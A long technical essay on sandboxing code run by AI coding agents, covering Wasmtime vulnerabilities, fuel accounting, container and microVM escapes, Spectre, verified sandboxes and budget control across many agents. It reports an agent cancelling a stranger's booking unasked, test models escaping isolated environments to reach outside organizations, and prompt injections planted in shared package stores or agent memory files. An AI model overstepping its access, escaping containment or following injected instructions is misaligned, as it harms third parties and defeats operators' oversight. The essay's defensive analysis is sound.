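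The April announcement lists the Cranelift code generator as formally verified, but the proofs it describes cover only the lowering rules, not the whole compiler. A flaw made public in October, CVE-2026-115889, was in how the compiler numbers a program's intermediate values. It stored these numbers in too few bits, so a large enough function could cause an overflow and make the compiler confuse one value with another. The flaw scored 9.9, and Debian describes it as a possible sandbox escape on any processor with the default compiler.

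Two of the four versions recommended in the April announcement, 36.0.7 and 42.0.2, still had this compiler flaw. The records list version 43.0.0, which was already out in April, as fixed. Users of the older version 36, which the developers still supported, had to wait for 36.0.19. The reassurance about x86-64 was accurate for April's two critical flaws, but it didn't mean that x86-64 hosts were safe from escapes.

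### When the fuel count went backward

The proof that every guest stops assumes that the runtime never loses track of fuel already used. Wasmtime broke this assumption in versions 47.0.0 to 48.0.2 and in version 49.0.0. *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, from stack.watch, describes the flaw, CVE-2026-115390, which scored 6.9. After certain newer kinds of function call, a guest could reset the count, erasing the record of fuel used during the call.

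A function should reload the fuel total after every call it makes. If it kept using the old total, run time would grow exponentially while fuel use grew linearly, which matches the behavior described in the record.

Consider a chain of n functions in which each calls the next one twice and also uses c units of its own. The total work is

c × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = c × (2ⁿ − 1).

A correct counter would record that many units. If the runtime drops the fuel used inside each call from its count when the call finishes, the count never includes more than one function at each level of the chain, so it never exceeds c × n. With c = 10 and n = 60, the runtime would count at most 600 units for work that takes about 365 years at a billion instructions a second, so the guest would never exhaust Willison's budget of 20 million units.

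The guest in this example would eventually stop, but a host that relied on fuel to make it pause wouldn't regain control of the thread until then, and a timer that depended on those pauses couldn't fire. An epoch deadline or a separate program that kills the process after 60 seconds would have provided a second limit, because neither uses the fuel count.

The checks that stop a guest can also introduce flaws. Wasmtime 46 began checking fuel and epochs in the middle of long operations such as copying memory. If a host canceled a guest at one of these checks and kept using the guest's data, it could encounter a half-finished operation, which in some cases could corrupt memory. stack.watch gives this flaw a score of only 2, and hosts that discarded a guest's data after stopping it were not affected.

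### Files that read-only access didn't protect

For a program that sorts a file, several less severe flaws matter at least as much as those in the compiler. The host gives the sort read-only access to its input so that a failed run can't destroy the original list. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Hickey, 2026) announced a fix for a flaw that let some guests get around this restriction. A guest could ask to empty a file when opening it, and Wasmtime didn't treat that request as a write.

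The flaw affected only hosts that let a guest change a folder's structure but not the contents of its files. Wasmtime's command-line tool was unaffected because it never uses that combination of permissions. In July, the developers fixed a related flaw in how Wasmtime renames files and gives a file a second name. The flaw let a guest overwrite files it should only have been able to read.

A flaw made public in October went further. Wasmtime mishandled symbolic links whose names end in a slash, so a guest with write access to any folder could read and write every file the host process could reach. Debian lists macOS and older Linux kernels as affected. Newer Linux kernels have a system call, `openat2`, that can keep a path inside a given folder.

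The Wasm-only coding agent gives its guests write access to a folder on the user's computer. On a Mac with an affected version of Wasmtime, a hostile sorting program could therefore have read the user's private key, even though it had a handle only to the project folder. The agent's log would still have listed only that folder.

### Why the number of flaws jumped

stack.watch, which uses data from NVD, lists 62 Wasmtime vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 3 in 2025. No year from 2021 to 2025 had more than 8. For all of the Bytecode Alliance's software, the totals are 65 and 6. The figures for 2025 aren't exact, because the April announcement implies four Wasmtime advisories that year, but the increase is more than tenfold on either count.

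This could mean that the code got worse or that people searched it better. The dates and version numbers support both explanations. Of the 62 vulnerabilities, 42 have dates between October 2 and November 13:

| Oldest affected version | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 36 or earlier | 16 |
| 39 to 42 | 3 |
| 46 or later | 23 |

Version 36 was already in use in November 2025. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11* (Crichton, 2025) announced fixes for it and other versions, none for a bug above low severity. Most of the 16 older flaws were probably already in version 36, along with several that the April search found. The 2025 total was therefore low partly because people had not yet found flaws that already existed.

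The 23 flaws in version 46 or later became public when version 46 was less than six months old, since version 45 came out in late May. Many involve the newest version of WASI or the newest kinds of function call, but some of the code may be older than the release. Wasmtime's policy counts a bug as a vulnerability only if it affects a tier 1 feature, so promoting an existing feature to tier 1 can raise the total without any new code.

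The April search also didn't find every flaw in the code it covered. Its agents missed another critical flaw in one of the areas they had concentrated on. That flaw, which became public in October, affected Cranelift on aarch64 when a single instruction had more than about 256,000 possible destinations. If a search finds nothing in its third week, flaws may still remain that its tools can't find.

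More than half of the 42 flaws let a guest crash the host or exhaust its memory. Only five allow an outright escape, three through memory or control of the program and two through files. An operator who runs one guest in each process can tolerate a crash much better than an escape.

Better searching for flaws makes Wasmtime safer only if operators install the fixes. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) gave users three days' notice of the April release. Debian's stable release still supplies version 26.0.1, and Debian lists 33 open security issues for it. At least two of those flaws began in later versions, so the total is too high, but others do affect 26.0.1.

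Attackers can use similar tools, and the April agents confirmed bugs by producing working attacks. A language model may also have written the guest code, so a host can't assume that the code is too simple to exploit a compiler bug.

### Are containers and virtual machines sounder?

Moving guests out of Wasm would replace these flaws with others. Vulnerability counts can't show which boundary is better, because projects count differently. Since 2024, Linux's developers have assigned vulnerability numbers to nearly every bug fix that might affect security, and this produces thousands of entries a year. Many concern hardware or features that a given host never uses.

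Code size is only a rough guide to how far a boundary can be trusted, because the code a guest can reach matters more than the total. Linux has about 40 million lines, most of them in drivers that a given machine never loads. Firecracker has about 50,000, and Cranelift, Wasmtime's compiler, has about 200,000. But a Firecracker host also relies on Linux's virtual machine code, and a Wasmtime host relies on the whole kernel.

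An ordinary container lets the guest reach much of the host kernel. Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw from 2022, let a program change files it had permission only to read. A sorting program in a container could have used it to alter the original list, even with the input folder set to read-only. The host could have blocked the attack with a seccomp filter, because the attack depended on a system call that sorting doesn't need.

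Google pays researchers to break out of a test system built on containers, and in 2023 it reviewed 42 Linux attacks they had submitted. About 60 percent used *io_uring*, a fast method for reading and writing data, so a host that blocked it would have stopped most of them. This is good evidence for filtering system calls, although the share partly reflects where researchers chose to look.

The programs that set up a container can also fail. In November 2025, the developers of runc, which starts most containers, fixed three flaws that could let a malicious container escape. In one, a container replaced a file with a symbolic link, and runc followed the link while preparing the sandbox. Wasmtime's file flaws involved similar mistakes, so checking paths safely is difficult with either type of boundary.

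gVisor and microVMs reduce how much of the host's kernel a guest can attack. In 2020, gVisor blocked an attack on a flaw in Linux's network code because it handled those network operations in its own kernel. gVisor has had bugs too. One recorded in 2023 let a guest with administrator rights inside the sandbox crash gVisor's kernel, but that stopped only the guest's own sandbox.

Virtual machines have also had flaws that let guests escape. In 2021, Google's security research team Project Zero published an attack on Linux's virtual machine code that let a guest take over an AMD host without exploiting the monitor. The attack required *nested virtualization*, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. A sorting program doesn't need that, and a host can turn it off. In 2019, Firecracker had a memory flaw in the code that carries messages between guest and host. An attacker who exploited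 it would still have faced the namespaces and system-call filter around the monitor.

These cases favor gVisor or a microVM over an ordinary container for hostile code, mainly because the guest has fewer ways to reach the host's kernel. They don't show that either is sounder than Wasmtime. Wasmtime's developers searched their code intensively in 2026 and published the results, so another boundary may have fewer known flaws only because people have searched it less.

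### Leaks through a shared processor

A guest can sometimes read data from outside its sandbox even when all the software is correct. *Spectre*, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors guess what a program will do next. In a simple case, it works as follows:

1. A program checks that a position is inside a block of memory before reading from it.
2. The attacker runs the check many times with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
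3. The attacker supplies a position outside the block. While the processor waits for the result of the check, it guesses that the position is valid and reads the secret value there.
4. The processor uses the secret value to choose another address and reads from it too.
5. The check fails, and the processor discards both results. But the second read has left data in the cache.
6. The attacker times reads from several addresses. The fastest one is in the cache, which reveals the secret value.

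Every instruction the guest completes is allowed, so a monitor that checks completed instructions detects no violation. Fuel limits don't help either, because the attack uses ordinary instructions and relatively few of them.

Wasm is particularly exposed to Spectre because many guests can share one process, and the processor's normal memory protection doesn't separate them. According to the Bytecode Alliance, Wasmtime has a few basic defenses. It protects the bounds checks on function tables and sends certain multiway jumps to a predictable place during speculative execution. With its default memory layout, Wasmtime doesn't insert bounds checks before ordinary memory accesses, so there are none for the processor to speculate past. If the host chooses a layout that needs these checks, Wasmtime protects them too. The developers describe Spectre defenses as a subject of continuing research.

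Separate processes and virtual machines make these attacks harder but don't eliminate them, because guests on the same core share some of the hardware that makes the guesses. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published *VMScape*, an attack from inside a virtual machine on the monitor outside it. On some AMD processors, it read the monitor's memory at about 32 bytes a second, so an attacker who had already found a 256-bit key there could copy it in about one second.

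Linux's developers responded by clearing the processor's record of past guesses when control passes from the guest to the monitor. A host can also avoid running guests that don't trust each other on the same core, or reserve a whole machine for one customer. For someone sorting files on a laptop, the simplest protection is to keep valuable keys out of the process that runs the guest. This removes the easiest target, though some attacks across processes can still succeed.

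### Sandboxes with proofs

Researchers have built sandboxes with machine-checked guarantees. Each guarantee covers only part of the trusted computing base and takes the rest for granted:

| System | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | an operating system kernel's C code matches its specification | the C compiler, some hand-written machine code, the start-up code and the hardware |
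| VeriWasm, 2021 | a compiled guest stays within its own memory and jumps only to permitted places | the checker, its model of the processor and the runtime |
| vWasm, 2022 | every program that the compiler produces stays inside its sandbox | the proof tool, the model of the processor and the host's functions |
| WaVe, 2023 | host functions use only permitted memory, files and network addresses | the Wasm compiler, the verification tools and a description of the system calls |

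vWasm proves a property of the compiler once, so nobody has to check each guest. VeriWasm checks the machine code the compiler produces, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, much as proof-carrying code doesn't require trust in the code's producer. This approach suits a compiler that changes every month, because it doesn't rely on a proof about the compiler that an update could invalidate unnoticed. If a compiler bug made the guest's code unsafe, the checker would reject it, provided that the checker and its assumptions are correct.

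WaVe covers the host calls, where Wasmtime had its file flaws. Its proof would rule out a mistake such as emptying a read-only file if the specification correctly classifies that operation as a write. If the specification contained the same mistake as Wasmtime, the proof would still succeed. The proof also depends on the kernel carrying out each system call as WaVe describes it.

seL4 shows how much work a complete proof can take. Its first version had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 200,000 lines and many years of expert work. Later work checked the compiled machine code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the C compiler. A host can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, but the proof doesn't cover Linux or the programs inside it.

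None of these results proves that a guest can't learn secrets from the processor's cache, because their models leave out instructions that the processor runs on a guess and later discards. They also don't show that a guest's answer is correct or that the guest finishes in a reasonable time. Within those limits, they are much stronger evidence that the boundary holds than a search that found no bugs. Their main disadvantage is that most hosts need features, processors or programs that the verified systems don't support.

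### Putting one boundary inside another

A host that can't fully rely on any one boundary can use two. It might run the sort in Wasmtime and put the whole Wasmtime process inside a microVM. A guest that exploited a bug in Cranelift would gain control of the Wasmtime process, but it would need a second flaw to reach the host.

The benefit depends on how often both boundaries fail at once. If A and B are the events that each has a flaw an attacker can use, then

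P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose, for illustration, that each boundary has such a flaw on 5 percent of days. If the flaws occur independently, an attacker could get through both boundaries on 0.25 percent of days, or about one day a year. If the second boundary has a flaw on half of the days when the first does, the attacker could get through both on 2.5 percent of days, or about nine days a year. Two boundaries that share weaknesses therefore give much less protection than two unrelated ones.

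Namespaces, cgroups, seccomp and Landlock all depend on the same kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can defeat all of them. They still work well together against other failures. For example, if the host starts Wasmtime in a mount namespace that contains only the input and output folders, a guest that exploits the symbolic link flaw can reach every file the process can, but that includes little beyond the folders it was already given. The user's private key stays out of reach, without the overhead of a virtual machine.

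The order of the boundaries matters too, because each one keeps an attacker from reaching some of the next one's weak points. A Wasm guest can't make its own system calls, so it usually has to escape the runtime before it can attack the kernel. If the runtime is inside a microVM, the escaped code would then have to get past the guest kernel or attack the monitor directly through an emulated disk or network card.

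Two boundaries in different software may still share a processor, so a Spectre-type attack might let a guest read secrets across both without breaking either. Defenses that appear separate can also depend on the same setting, as when turning off one of Wasmtime's protections turned off another. If one operator maintains both the runtime and the monitor and forgets to update them, known flaws in each are likely to stay open at the same time.

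An outer boundary also can't protect what is inside it. If one Wasmtime process holds 100 customers' files, a guest that takes over the process can read all of them without attacking the microVM around it. The host has to put each customer's guests in a separate process or microVM and keep credentials outside it.

The operator can also make the same mistake in both layers. If the microVM can access the user's whole home folder, and the host then gives the Wasm guest a handle to that folder, the sorting program can read the private key even though both boundaries work as designed.

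## Does a bounded run make a bounded system?

Even if the fuel counter counts every unit and no guest ever escapes its sandbox, the system as a whole can still use far more resources than its operator intended, act on a wrong answer, or do harm through a folder or web address that the host allows.

### Adding up the runs

By default, the Wasm-only coding agent gets 20 billion units of fuel per run. If an agent makes 500 runs in a day and an operator has 40 such agents, together they can use

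20 billion × 500 × 40 = 4 × 10¹⁴ units

a day, or about 111 hours of processor time at a billion instructions a second. Disk space adds up in the same way. If each of the 20,000 runs writes a new 15 MB list, the lists take up 300 GB, although no run comes close to a disk limit of 512 MiB.

The fuel budget limits only the number of instructions in each run. The harness sets how many runs an agent may make, and whoever can start agents decides how many there are. The total number of instructions is unlimited if either of those numbers is.

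*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking evidence that a remote computer is running the software it claims to run. The remote computer can supply its own Wasm program for interpreting the evidence, and the system runs that program in Wasmtime with a fuel budget. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that fuel limits each run, but an attacker can submit any number of requests. The service around TrustMee therefore has to limit how many it accepts.

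If all 40 agents share a machine, a cgroup around them helps by limiting how fast they work, but it doesn't limit how much they do in total. With a quota of four cores, 111 processor-hours of work would take nearly 28 hours, and the agents could then continue working. A cgroup also can't limit agents on other machines or the cost of querying a model.

### One account for many agents

Agents that check only their own spending can't protect a budget they share. *Global Coherence* (2026) shows this with two agents that share an unspent budget of 10. Each confirms that 6 is less than 10, then spends 6. Both checks are correct, but the total is 12. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, because neither agent can see what the other has spent.

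The paper proposes that the operator either keep a single ledger that checks the total before approving any resource use, or give each agent a fixed share. Fixed shares need no communication, but one agent can't use what another leaves unused.

A ledger should deduct the whole budget before each run and return the unused part afterwards. If it deducts fuel only when a run ends, all 40 agents can read a balance of 20 billion units, start their runs, and together use 800 billion. The ledger should also reserve a little extra, because a guest can exceed its budget before the next check. If every run exceeded its budget by 160 million units, the 20,000 runs would use 3.2 trillion more, or 0.8 percent of the total.

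*Agent Contracts* (2026) combines shares with a common pool. The coordinator holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, and divides the rest among the agents equally, according to the estimated difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes into the pool. If the operator in the example capped use at 100 trillion units a day and held back 10 percent, each of the 40 agents would start with 2.25 trillion units, enough for 112 full runs.

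Agents that can start other agents need a further rule. If every agent can start three more, each with a fresh budget, down to five levels below the first, an operator who starts one agent can end up with 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires each agent's own use, plus the budgets it gives to the agents it starts, to fit within its budget.

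The proof that this limits the whole tree works from the bottom up. An agent that starts no others can't exceed its budget. If each child agent keeps its branch within the budget its parent gave it, then those branches and the parent's own use fit within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the first agent shows that the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget. Retries don't break the rule because they draw on the same budget. A program can check a planned tree in one pass before anyone queries a model, but it must check again if an agent starts another that wasn't in the plan.

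Refunds can still let total use exceed the budget. Suppose an agent gives its last 20 billion units to a worker on another machine and gets no reply. It assumes the worker has failed, takes the units back and gives them to a second worker. If the first worker was only slow, both finish, and together they use 40 billion units. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies this double spending as a gap in the parent-and-child rule. The paper treats a balanced ledger and actual use within the budget as separate properties, because the first doesn't guarantee the second. The simplest safe policy is to return a budget only after confirming that the run has stopped. A host can confirm this easily for its own Wasm guests, but not for a worker on a machine it can't reach.

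*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, uses the Rust compiler to prevent another kind of double spending. Its budgets are values that only one part of a program can own at a time. When an agent splits its budget with a worker, the original value ceases to exist, and the compiler rejects any code that uses it again. This check doesn't by itself keep spending under the cap, because the price of a model's reply depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance. The program also needs a cautious estimate of the price before each query.

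### Spending that can't be reversed

Even if a host counts fuel exactly, it may stop an agent too late. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent may already have run up a large bill or done something irreversible by the time a system kills it for exceeding a limit. Sending an email takes few instructions, so an agent could send thousands before its fuel ran low.

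*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a separate account that charges each action for the loss that would remain after every available remedy. The charge might be almost nothing for deleting a file with a recent backup, and the full amount for a payment to a stranger. In the paper's example, there are 50 agents, and each agent's charges count toward its own limit, its workflow's limit and a $250,000 limit for the whole customer. As the balance falls, the system approves fewer actions, and in the extreme it approves none.

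Setting the charges is the difficult part. Instructions are easy to count, but the damage from an email depends on its content and recipients. If the charge is too low, a run can stay within its limit on paper while the real losses exceed it, much as Ethereum operations with gas charges set too low could use excessive resources within the gas limits.

### A wrong answer within every limit

Suppose the sorting program orders names by character code, which puts every capital letter before every lowercase one, so "de Silva" comes after "Zimmerman". The program still finishes within its budget, accesses only its own folders and reports no error.

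Another program then uses the list to decide which accounts to close. It looks up each account holder's name by *binary search*. It compares the name with the one in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million names. The program ignores case when it compares names, so it relies on the list being sorted the same way. When it looks up "de Silva", it finds "Martin" in the middle and continues in the first half, but the name is at the end of the list. It finds no match and closes de Silva's account. If 2 percent of the names begin with a small letter, almost 20,000 members could lose their accounts.

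Each program is correct by its own definition of alphabetical order. Tighter resource limits on the second program wouldn't help, because it is meant to close accounts and each closure takes little computation. The sandbox isn't at fault either, and even a compiler bug that caused the same misordering would fall outside Wasmtime's definition of a vulnerability.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues make the same distinction for TrustMee. The sandbox protects the host from the supplied Wasm program, but anyone who relies on the result still has to trust that program. If the operator has approved a program that interprets the evidence incorrectly, TrustMee can't detect the mistake.

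The second program could have detected the wrong order by checking the list with its own comparison rule before using it. The check would have failed at "de Silva", which follows a name beginning with Z. A check straight after the sort, using the sorting program's rule, would have passed. This is the end-to-end argument applied to two programs. The second program's check would add one million comparisons to the roughly 20 million needed to look up a million accounts.

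If the sorted list passes an order check and has the same lines as the original, it is complete and in the order the second program needs. These checks don't show whether the original list was up to date. If someone supplied last year's file, every new member would still lose their account.

### Holding back the result

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes a procedure called Commit Boundary, which puts several checks around a single run:

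1. The harness parses the generated code and rejects it if the syntax is invalid.
2. It estimates the risk from the code's use of system calls, files and the network. If the risk is high, it blocks the code or asks a person to approve it.
3. It runs the code in a container with limits on time, memory and network access, and rejects the result if the run fails.
4. It checks the output, records the run in a log, and passes the result on.

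The first two steps can reject code before it runs, though the second relies on an estimate that may be wrong. The container limits what the code can do while it runs. Only the fourth step checks the output, and its reliability depends on how well the operator has defined valid output. The harness makes this check after the code has run, so if the container has network access, the code may already have sent data out, and rejecting the output won't bring the data back.

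Maloyan estimates that the procedure adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container has to start from scratch. In a benchmark of 847 scenarios, a set of six defenses that includes it cut the average success rate of attacks from 53.7 to 12.4 percent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much Commit Boundary contributed. The models tested were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Other systems extend the delay to a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction. Changes to local files remain reversible, and actions that affect the outside world wait in a queue. The runtime examines the whole sequence before it makes the changes permanent and releases the queued actions. This can reveal a problem that no single step shows. For example, reading a confidential list and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the list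 is not. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly passes on a step's effects only after validating them, and otherwise undoes or compensates for them.

In the account example, the harness could save the proposed closures to a file instead of carrying them out. A count of 20,000 closures on a day that normally has 50 would be a clear warning, even if nobody had thought to check the order of the list. Staging ensures that nothing outside has changed yet, but a later check must still determine whether the changes are right.

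A person can make that check, but the value of their approval depends on what they see. Users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's requests, and they are often judging single commands mid-task. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. They wait for signs of trouble instead of judging each step. That works for a slow, visible mistake, but not for an email that has already been sent. A reviewer can judge a summary such as "close 20,000 accounts, 19,950 more than usual" much more easily than the program's source code. Approval then shows that someone with authority accepted the change as described, so the harness has to write the description itself rather than rely on the guest's.

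A model can do some of the checking, but its errors add up over many runs, so a low failure rate for one run is weak evidence about a system that runs all day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If 20 of the day's 20,000 runs contained such an action, it would miss three or four of them. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In one benchmark, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times.

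### Harm through an allowed channel

A sandbox controls which resources a guest can reach, but it often has much less control over what the guest does with them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, gives the example of an agent that was booking a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking system and used it to cancel a stranger's reservation without being asked. The booking system should have refused the cancellation, but it didn't check whose reservation the agent was changing.

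CoSAI concludes that an agent's permission should specify whose data it may act on, what it may do and under what conditions, as well as which service it may contact. An agent that starts another should pass on no more authority than it has. For the sorting system, permission to "use the accounts service" would be too broad. Permission to read the account list, but not close accounts, would cover the lookup and leave closures to a separate step.

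Even a narrow permission leaves some risk. Maloyan describes a defense that fixes the permitted tools and arguments before the agent reads any untrusted data. Instructions hidden in that data can't add to what is permitted, but they can still lead the agent to make a permitted call for a harmful purpose. A cryptographic signature on the call doesn't prevent this, because it shows where the call came from and that nobody altered it, not why the agent made it.

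A shared folder can also carry instructions between agents. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that ran in separate sandboxes but shared a store of downloaded software packages. The agents found they could leave instructions there that changed what other agents did. Green warns that email and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. Fuel can't prevent this, because writing a short message takes very little computation. It can also happen without a sandbox breach, since the host deliberately gave all the sandboxes access to the store.

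The recipient can be a later run of the same agent. Many agents keep files between sessions, such as notes and project instructions. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions get into one of these files, the agent loads them again each time it starts. Discarding the guest's memory after every run, as Wasmtime does after a trap, doesn't remove those instructions. The host could start each task with a clean copy of the folder, but the agent would also lose its useful notes. As a compromise, the agent could propose changes to these files, and the harness could show them to the user before saving them.

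### Is the list of folders complete?

The Wasm-only agent's designer claims that its log covers every possible side effect of a turn, namely the files named in the agent's editing commands and the folders the agent grants to the programs it runs.

This is a nearly correct list of the places where a run can write directly. It leaves out the agent's compiler, which writes a finished module, and its download tool, which writes a library's source code to the project. The log also records calls to these tools, so a complete list would be easy to produce. The list names whole folders, so it doesn't show which files a program changed. Comparing each folder before and after the run would show that.

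Data can also leave the machine without any change to a file. The model searches the public index of Rust libraries by sending queries to an outside server. If a guest prints a confidential name from the list, the output goes into the model's prompt, and the model could include the name in its next search. The log would show that query, but the list of folders wouldn't.

The claim fails more seriously when another program uses the folder later. Suppose the sorting program can write only to the folder `out`. Every night, an import program reads the lists in `out` and updates the member database, and a mailing program then emails everyone whose record has changed. The sorting run can therefore lead to a million emails, even though its log lists only one folder.

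To find everything a run could affect, an operator can start with the granted folders and add every place that a program changes after reading from them. The operator then repeats this with the new places until there are none left to add. In the example, this gives `out`, the database and the members' inboxes. The Wasm agent's log provides only the starting point, because the other programs aren't part of the agent.

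Running the files is riskier than reading them, because a guest can plant code in a project's build scripts, and that code later runs with all of the user's rights. Configuration files can have the same effect. Anthropic describes a flaw, now fixed, in which Claude Code read a project's settings, which could include a command to run at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

The designer's log is still useful because it shows which folders to inspect after a bad run. A host can make the log more informative by giving the guest an empty output folder that no other program uses. The harness can then check the result and copy only the expected file to `out`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) applies similar ideas to a whole file system. Its system shows the user what an agent's commands changed, makes those changes reversible, and requires permission before any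 change that can't be undone.

### The boundary as designed and as deployed

All of this assumes that the sandbox in use matches what its designers intended. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing in an isolated environment had reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that models under test had reached the systems of three real organizations from environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

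A description of a sandbox's boundary is weak evidence that a particular deployment enforces it. A proof that a guest without network functions can't reach the internet doesn't help if someone has linked those functions by mistake. Pirch and colleagues similarly found that several protections failed in practice in the four agents they studied, and that running the agents securely required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

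CoSAI recommends testing the boundary before every deployment. For the sorting system, the host could run a small test program that tries to:

- loop forever on a small fuel budget
- use more memory than its cap allows
- read a harmless test file outside its folders
- write to the read-only input folder
- connect to a test server that the operator controls

The host should start real work only if every attempt fails in the expected way. It should repeat the tests after any change to the runtime or its settings. These tests show that the limits are active and the most obvious routes are closed, but they can't rule out other routes.

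The host also needs to monitor real runs, because a boundary that fails silently can stay broken for months. Searching the logs later is less reliable. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

### What each requirement needs

The table assumes that the fuel counter and the sandbox work correctly and that the host has configured both as intended.

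| Requirement | What fuel shows | What the host sandbox shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run stops | the guest executes a limited number of instructions, but it may wait indefinitely in a host call | a timer ends the run even if the guest is waiting | a test that both limits are active |
| All runs together stay within a budget | nothing beyond each run | a shared cgroup limits the rate on one machine | one account that reserves each budget before the run starts |
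| The machine stays usable | little, unless the host prices every host call | caps on processor time, memory and processes | disk quotas and tests of the slowest host calls |
| The guest reaches only what the host granted | nothing | direct access stays within the granted folders and addresses | a test of the deployed settings |
| Later programs do no harm with the guest's files | nothing | nothing once another program reads or runs them | a list of those programs and a check before they get the files |
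| The answer is correct | nothing | nothing | a check against the definition used by the next step |
| Secrets stay secret | nothing, and a stop can itself reveal information | the guest can't read a key kept outside | a proof of non-interference if the guest has to read confidential data |
| Actions that can't be undone are intended | nothing | blocked services stay out of reach | narrow permissions, staging and informed approval |
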